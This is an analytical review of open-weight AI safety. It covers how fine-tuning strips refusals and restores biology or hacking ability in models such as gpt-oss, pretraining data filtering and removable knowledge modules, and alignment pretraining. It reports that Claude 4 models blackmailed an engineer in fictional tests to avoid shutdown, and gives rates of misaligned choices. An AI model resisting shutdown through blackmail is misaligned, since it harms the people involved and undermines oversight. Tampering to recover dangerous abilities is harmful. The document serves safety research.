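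Extra refusal training helps against casual misuse, but it probably adds very little against someone willing to fine-tune the model, to judge by every independent test of such defences so far. Meta's announcement reports no test of a version without refusals, although the company has promised a full evaluation report. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning the model on the day of its release. Most people will use these tools for ordinary purposes, but a developer that expects users to modify its model has more reason to test modified versions.

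Meta could have defended the release without relying on refusals. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were already public, so the release may have given attackers little they didn't already have. But that ranking is of general ability, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at virology.

Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance. The terms of the open release look commercial. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to offer products built on Muse Spark Open, so small firms get it free and large ones have to negotiate. Anyone who wants the best model must go to Meta. Meta could show that safety also mattered by publishing what both models can do without their refusals. The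 safety explanation would be much more convincing if Muse Wonder crossed a danger threshold and Muse Spark Open stayed well below it.

### OpenAI's earlier choices

OpenAI has been more explicit about its mixed motives. In a comment to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, watched for misuse, and published the full model after finding little. In 2020, it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through its own service. It said at the time that selling access would help pay for research and that hosting the model would let it respond to misuse.

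As an example of such a response, the comment describes how OpenAI and Microsoft found hackers working for several governments using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and cut off their access. The companies could not have done this if the weights had been public.

The safety reason for withholding GPT-3's weights became weaker as other companies caught up. By the time of the comment, anyone could download Llama 2 70B, a better model than the original GPT-3, so keeping GPT-3's weights private no longer prevented much misuse. OpenAI still hadn't published them, and safety doesn't explain that choice well. It may have seen no point in releasing an outdated model.

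In the same comment, OpenAI accepted the central claim of the thin-layer view, writing that malicious users with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards. It concluded that developers should test how such users could modify a model, including by fine-tuning, and a year later it had to apply this to a model of its own.

### The delay and release of gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight language model in June 2025 but postponed it twice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to a research result he called "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. On July 11, he announced a second delay to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo.

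OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on August 5. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on standard tests. OpenAI published a paper alongside the models explaining how it had estimated the worst harm that releasing them could cause.

### Worst-case testing

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a flaw in how developers assessed earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. The developers estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests, which doesn't account for attackers modifying the model after release.

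The team therefore assumed that the refusals would be gone. To check this assumption, they trained a version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

OpenAI's researchers then tested how much a capable attacker could increase the model's dangerous abilities. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's best internal training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking. Few outsiders could do this better. They didn't try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the danger threshold in that area.

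To assess absolute danger, the team compared the modified models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To assess marginal risk, the team compared the modified models with the strongest open models of the time, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

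The argument can be put in symbols. For a model *m*, let

*W*(*m*) = max { capability(*m*′) : *m*′ is a version of *m* within the attacker's means }

On this reasoning, a developer can publish *m* if *W*(*m*) is below the danger threshold and not much higher than *W* for the best model already public. A developer can't try every modification, so its measured *W*(*m*) may be too low, which makes a release look safer than it is. OpenAI also underestimated *W* for its competitors' models because it tested them without fine-tuning, which makes gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did.

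### What OpenAI found

Refusals had hidden much of the released model's ability in biology. It scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The modified version was much weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it stayed below the experts even after extra training. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four more tests that Wallace and colleagues worked on with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528.

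The original model never refused during the hacking tests, so refusals were not hiding any hacking ability. Extra training hardly helped, because the model tended to fail for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in the relevant general skills. No model in the comparison, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

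OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish.

The researchers list several ways in which they may have underestimated the danger. Their training dataset was small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker could use better tools around the model, or train it further on the kind of dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful work.

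### What outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI showed its methods to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. As a result, it added training data on laboratory procedures, built a new test from procedures that nobody had put online, and updated an old virology test.

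METR (2025) published its own account, which OpenAI had the right to review and approve under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR found that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the six most urgent recommendations.

METR's remaining request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasons for them. This is a serious gap, because the case for release depends on o3 being safely below the High threshold. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 or worse, but they can't see how close o3 was to High.

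METR also noted a case the tests left out. A biotechnology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the improved model, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

Another weakness, visible in OpenAI's own account, is that a model's marginal risk depends on which other models are available. When the company began comparing gpt-oss with open models, the main competitor was DeepSeek-R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. This supported its conclusion that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had shrunk within weeks although the model had barely changed. Wallace and colleagues recognise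 that small steps like this can add up, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The thin-layer view clearly shaped how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but it is harder to say whether it drove the decision to publish. OpenAI had announced the model before the tests were finished, and two days after the release it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. It had picked an open model that would cost it few sales, and such a model was also likely to pass the tests. The tests could still have stopped the release, and OpenAI delayed the model partly to carry them out. But nobody has yet seen what OpenAI does when a model it wants to publish fails. Wallace and colleagues expect the question to come up, since even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

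### Google and the Chinese developers

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only OpenAI's described tests under tampering. Google's documents for Gemma 3 and Alibaba's for Qwen3 each had one to three sentences about removing unsafe training data and nothing about tampering. DeepSeek's for R1 and Z.ai's for GLM-4.5 mentioned neither. IBM's for Granite had a whole section on data curation but also left out tampering.

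Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have done tests it didn't report. But governments and users can't know about these tests, and a developer that had found its model harmless even when it didn't refuse requests would have an obvious reason to publish the result.

Like Meta and OpenAI, Google publishes its weaker models, Gemma, and keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. It may think the Gemma models are too weak to be dangerous even if someone removes their refusals. It may just as well want to attract software developers without giving away the models it sells. Its published documents on Gemma 3 don't make its reasons clear.

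The leading Chinese developers publish models much closer to their best, so a rule of releasing only weaker models can't explain what they do. The models' refusals often don't matter much either. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its developer, Moonshot, removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, which is the clearest sign that a Chinese developer has acted on the belief that refusals won't hold. Moonshot was under threat of American sanctions at the time, so it may also have wanted to reassure Washington.

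Open release can also earn developers money. Lambert describes licences under which companies that host a model for paying customers must share revenue with its developer, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has such terms. He also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. A Chinese company that kept its weights private might find it even harder to win foreign customers, some of whom would not send their data to China. Commercial reasons seem to explain these companies' openness better than any view about safeguards.

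### Anthropic and the problem of two good reasons

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so it has never had to report a worst-case test for an open release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that open models may be riskier partly because it is difficult to put guardrails on them. Anthropic also depends on income from selling access to Claude, and it would lose most of that income by releasing the weights, even if nobody could remove the models' refusals.

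Safety is probably a sufficient reason to withhold the weights of the strongest closed models. Casper and colleagues note that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds, and the filters and account bans these companies partly rely on would stop working if the weights were published. The commercial reason would also be sufficient by itself, so a company's decision to withhold weights doesn't show which reason motivated it.

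Commercial and safety reasons for withholding weights can be told apart only in unusual cases. A company that withholds a harmless model is probably protecting its income, as OpenAI may have been with GPT-3 by 2024. A company that gives up a profitable release because a modified version failed a test is acting for safety reasons. Anthropic's delays and restrictions on its own closed models show that it will sometimes accept commercial losses for safety, but they are little evidence of why it keeps weights private.

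Outsiders can rarely identify such cases because companies disclose so little. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), Stella Biderman, who helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* study, says the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, so nobody outside knows how much dangerous material they leave out. As a partial remedy, METR suggests that developers publish their risk thresholds in advance and not adjust them for each new model. If they also published the scores of versions without refusals, anyone could see when a company had withheld a model that passed or released one that failed.

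## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. Several large developers say they filter dangerous material out of their training data, but they don't publish the details, so most of the evidence on filtering comes from researchers who train smaller models.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed only in whether and how strictly the team filtered the data, so any difference in their knowledge came from the filtering.

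The filter has two stages. First, a simple program checks each document for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside writing on the relevant biology. More than 90% of documents pass this check. A small classifier, a language model that sorts text into two groups, then processes the rest and removes those that are about the dangerous subject. Because the classifier processes so few documents, it needed only 0.83% of the computing used to train a model. Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

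For the pretraining data, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.42% of all documents. Many of these were harmless, but the team preferred losing good text to letting dangerous text through. In midtraining, the stricter of its two main filters also removed everything the word list caught, while the milder one used the classifier and removed about half as much.

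To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but would be useful background for someone planning an attack. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, except that the stricter filter slightly lowered general knowledge scores.

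The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, the kind the test questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness because they expect that enough good data would eventually teach the model the subject.

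The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. The method stopped working after a little tampering. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no specialized biology in them brought the knowledge back, but the filtered models did not gain it from the same articles. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept most of it out.

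Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts. The team made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but every combination of defences failed when someone both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

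How much this matters depends on how hard the right text is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find it with a search tool could also read it without the model. But experts search the web better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model trained without the dangerous material would find less with a search tool than one trained on it, though they know of no test of this in large models. Answering a question from one abstract is also much easier than carrying out a real project, which might draw on dozens of papers and on practical skills that no paper describes.

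The team also tried adding false documents about the dangerous subject to the midtraining data, expecting them to make the model harder to teach. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because it made the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

### The cost of teaching it back

Three hundred million tokens is far more than anyone needs to remove refusals, but fine-tuning on that many is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing. It concludes that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100, which is slightly too strong because the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the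 run. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands.

They hope the data will be the obstacle instead. The papers they used for fine-tuning came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material would also need experts to choose it. The expense and the need for experts would stop many people, but perhaps not a well-funded group, and one such group could share its modified model with everyone else.

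Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which most of the omitted data is public. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without these proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80, even for the largest model.

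Those tests measured how well the models predicted proteins, and nobody has worked out how such scores translate into an ability to cause harm. Still, filtering evidently offers little protection when the missing data is public and already in a form a model can learn from. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They did this because a model can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from occasional French phrases on English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well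 as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine, but they did more than leave text out. At regular intervals during pretraining, they made small changes to the weights that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, while one with the added suppression needed 2.1 million.

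Both numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the counts can't be compared directly because the tests are so different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* test factual knowledge.

The explanation for the resistance is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* need not come from the missing information, and that a model that lacks knowledge won't necessarily be slow to learn it. If this is right, the filtered models still started out ignorant, but developers should treat the published figures as results for particular attacks and not as the minimum effort any attack would take.

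Filtering may work better or worse on larger models. In the experiments on both medicine and proteins, it weakened the unwanted ability more as models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the published experiments can't settle the question for the largest models, which matter most.

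### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, including a vaccine researcher who needs the virology. A developer that wanted one version with the virology and another without it would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that provides both from a single training run.

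A language model consists of many blocks, and most of the neurons in a block belong to one large group. GRAM adds a small extra group, or module, to every block for each sensitive subject. If *h* is the input, *E*₁ the large general group and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ the modules, their combined output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

where each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

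During training, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token of virology text. Training on this text always updates the module, but it updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the model can work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the virology knowledge.

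The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and covered four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised software. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. The team tested five of these, one with no modules on and four with a single module on, against five models trained separately on data filtered to match. GRAM did about as well as the filtered models at keeping the wanted knowledge and excluding the rest, using a fifth of the training compute.

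Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it predicted the same text equally well. A ratio of 0.5 matches an ordinary model halfway through training. When the team deleted the subject labels from half the training data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, so GRAM had removed much more. A filter lets unlabelled virology through as ordinary text, whereas GRAM apparently still stored much of it in its virology module. This could be a real advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

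The team also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. But the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones. A developer concerned with what a model can do should give more weight to its absolute performance than to its gap with an unfiltered model.

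GRAM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test was easy because it used only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers expect more fine-tuning to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. A simpler method did about as well in the main comparison. It starts with a filtered model and stores each sensitive subject in a separate set of LoRA weights, though the sets worked less well when the team switched on several at once.

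A developer could use GRAM for an open release by deleting the sensitive modules before publication and keeping the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers. No leading company is known to have done so. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

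### Dangerous answers from safe data

A model could still work out dangerous answers after its developer removed every dangerous document from the training data. In MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and effects that Li and colleagues built, models used ordinary warnings about side effects to answer someone who wanted to cause those effects.

The models had 135 million parameters, and the researchers had taught them to refuse dangerous questions. The filtered model answered 43.2% of these questions after harmless fine-tuning, and 30.6% without any fine-tuning when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer. The rates were even higher, at 62.0% and 43.0%, when the dangerous statements were rewritten as warnings instead of removed.

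The stricter filter, which also removed the side effects, brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%.

This is a serious objection to filtering, but the invented world makes the inference unusually easy because the model only has to reverse a single fact. A model can't learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous by reversing a sentence in a medical textbook, because the textbook leaves out most of the steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, which used real text, harmless fine-tuning restored none of the missing biology.

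O'Brien and colleagues may have avoided the problem partly because their filter was closer to Li and colleagues' strict one. It removed nearly everything that used the subject's vocabulary, including harmless text, and seemed to weaken the model very little. But they tested for losses mostly on unrelated subjects and on school and college biology. A virologist asking about current research would probably have noticed a much larger loss. Strict filtering mainly harms legitimate specialists, and general tests are a poor way to detect that harm.

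Li and colleagues also assumed a closed model whose developer controls the fine-tuning service. Someone who has the weights has more freedom, so the problem is probably no smaller for open models. Li and colleagues designed their own remedy, Safety Reflection Pretraining, to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows.

### Which harms depend on separable knowledge

Filtering works best when a harm requires specific facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training data. This seems to be true of some biology. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. What the models learned from the remaining families did not make up for the missing data.

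Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole scientific field can build a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic within a field does not. This is probably because papers on neighbouring topics contain much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues also report that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether the method or its execution was at fault.

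Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming skill, as the modest effect of Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data suggests. Finding a flaw in a program mostly means reading code carefully and noticing what its author overlooked, which a good programming assistant also does.

GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, while the general part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also made the model worse at breaking into software, and there is little reason to expect that it would. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

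Fraud and propaganda are even harder to prevent by leaving knowledge out, because they need hardly any special knowledge. Writing a convincing scam email mostly takes the ability to write a good email, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model.

The boundary between separable and general knowledge may also move. A model that reasons better can work out more from the same textbooks, so a filter that is adequate for one model might not be enough for a later model trained on the same data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences for open models, but notes that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which abilities. Until they do, a developer that relies on a filter needs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

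### Ignorance and willingness

All these experiments test what a model knows and provide almost no evidence about its values. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained as assistants and did not refuse requests. They failed questions because they lacked the answers, and they gave the answers when the prompt contained them. A filtered model may be just as willing as any other to help with an attack.

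Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and in earlier studies some such models were easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a developer can remove. Rudeness or a readiness to obey, however, requires no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text. A model may also need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to recognise and avoid it.

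A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model with token filtering declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is much simpler than judging whether a request is harmful, and it may stop working once someone has taught the model the subject.

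## Values learned in pretraining and whether they survive later training

The thin-layer view implies that any language model would help with an attack if its refusals were removed, because pretraining gives it no particular values. Since the start of 2026, several teams have tested this by adding material about good behaviour to the training data before post-training begins. They found that this material affects a model's values considerably, but the evidence that these values are hard to remove is much weaker.

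### Documents about how AIs behave

The internet contains a great deal of writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. When someone prompts a base model to act as an AI assistant, it draws on this text to predict what such an assistant would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term "alignment prior" for how likely the model is to behave well or badly in that role before post-training. They tested whether different training documents would change it.

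Other teams had already tried to build human preferences into pretraining, including Korbak and colleagues in 2023. In 2025, Maini and colleagues removed harmful web text or rewrote it in a safer form to train a small model called SafeLM. Tice and colleagues made a narrower change, to what the model read about AI.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline learned from ordinary web text, and its pretraining came from the *Deep Ignorance* project. For another model, they used a list of words to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of synthetic documents, AIs took tempting chances to misbehave, while in the other they turned such chances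 down and the documents included the reasons. The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots.

To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or escape from a shutdown. About two-thirds of the questions were based on articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar scenarios. The rest were based on textbooks, and the team generated no documents for them so that it could see whether the effect carried over to new scenarios.

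The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the rate of misalignment, so such writing apparently makes models somewhat worse. Adding good examples helped far more. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered training data rarely showed an AI in a high-stakes situation, while the aligned documents often showed one considering the harmful option and rejecting it. Adding misaligned examples had little effect, perhaps because the web already contains so many.

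### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap remained when the team tested the models again with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with aligned examples chose it 9% of the time.

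This leaves open whether pretraining is a better place to teach values than post-training. The safety conversations dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and it may explain why post-training slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices in the model with aligned examples. Safety conversations about deception and power-seeking might have brought the baseline much closer to that model.

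The result for the model with misaligned examples is also hard to explain. After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. If values from pretraining simply persisted, it should have been the worst of the four. This may be because a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. But when the team added misaligned documents only towards the end of training, the harm lasted through post-training.

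Aligned documents also worked well when they came late. The team tried adding them only in midtraining, and only in a final billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from the new documents and half repeated from earlier training. In the base models, late documents had an even larger effect than documents spread over the whole of training. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2% for the model that had seen them throughout and 15.2% for the one that had seen them only in the final 1%. (The 9% above comes from tests with the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.)

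A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing base model without training a new one. But this success weakens one argument for expecting pretrained values to last. The argument is that a model builds everything else on what it learns first, and here the model learns the values only in the last 1% of training.

The method modestly reduced the models' abilities. Their average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The largest drops were 11 points each, on a test of everyday physical reasoning and a test of easy science questions. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

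### Whether the choices reflect values

A question with two options is a crude test of values. A model might learn that AIs in stories about successors and shutdowns pick the cooperative option, much as it learns that Paris is in France, and still behave badly on a long task. The models were too small for realistic long tasks, so Tice and colleagues describe their results as measuring tendencies rather than what a model would do.

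There are some signs of a broader change. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, although these covered similar themes. On a personality test, the model with aligned examples scored lower for psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The two-choice questions also seem to be a valid measure, because models the team had deliberately trained to misbehave did much worse on them.

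However, the documents hardly changed ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness. The team also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, but it helped much less than documents about high-stakes decisions. The models seem to have learned how an AI assistant behaves in a certain kind of dilemma, which is a narrower disposition than a settled unwillingness to help people cause harm.

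### Evidence from Claude

Anthropic has found signs of the same influence in its much larger models. In fictional dilemmas in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left gaps where Claude fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

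They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas gave the model tools such as email and let it act on its own. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have been tied partly to a character named Claude.

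Kutasov and colleagues then tried to improve the behavior the model would fall back on. They further trained a base model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had found little benefit from fiction. The stories for Claude may have been more useful because they gave the reasons behind characters' choices, and larger models may also learn more from stories.

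The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The effect can therefore survive post-training, but the reinforcement learning didn't test whether someone could remove it.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a lasting change can start during post-training. The team fine-tuned Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to around 1% in a test where the AI, rather than a user, faced the dilemma. The improvement also carried over to a broader set of alignment tests.

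Training on examples that closely resembled the test worked less well. Examples that only showed the model behaving well lowered the rate to just 15%. Examples that included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, but the benefit was narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Opus 4.5, which had the newer training, still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the character.

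Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier documents influence what a model learns later. They trained models on documents discussing a specification (a developer's written account of how its model should behave), then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. The same examples of good behaviour could come from many motives, and the documents apparently affect which one the model learns.

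### The elasticity theory

If a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover, it might also do so when someone fine-tunes it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and try to derive it mathematically.

They start from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A model that gives the next token a probability *p* can encode that token in −log₂ *p* bits, so a better predictor produces a shorter file. A model also has limited capacity, and Ji and colleagues treat its training on several datasets as an attempt to compress them all together. Suppose that it has learned a large dataset *D*₁, such as the pretraining text, and a small one *D*₂, such as the alignment examples. Someone then adds a little new data. The model now fits both older datasets slightly worse, and the theory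 predicts how the damage divides between them:

Δ₂ / Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset, and Δ is the increase in the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. The formula holds only up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less. OLMo 2's pretraining text was probably at least 5,000 times as large as its post-training data, so a small disturbance should do at least 5,000 times as much damage to what the model learned in post-training as to what it learned in pretraining.

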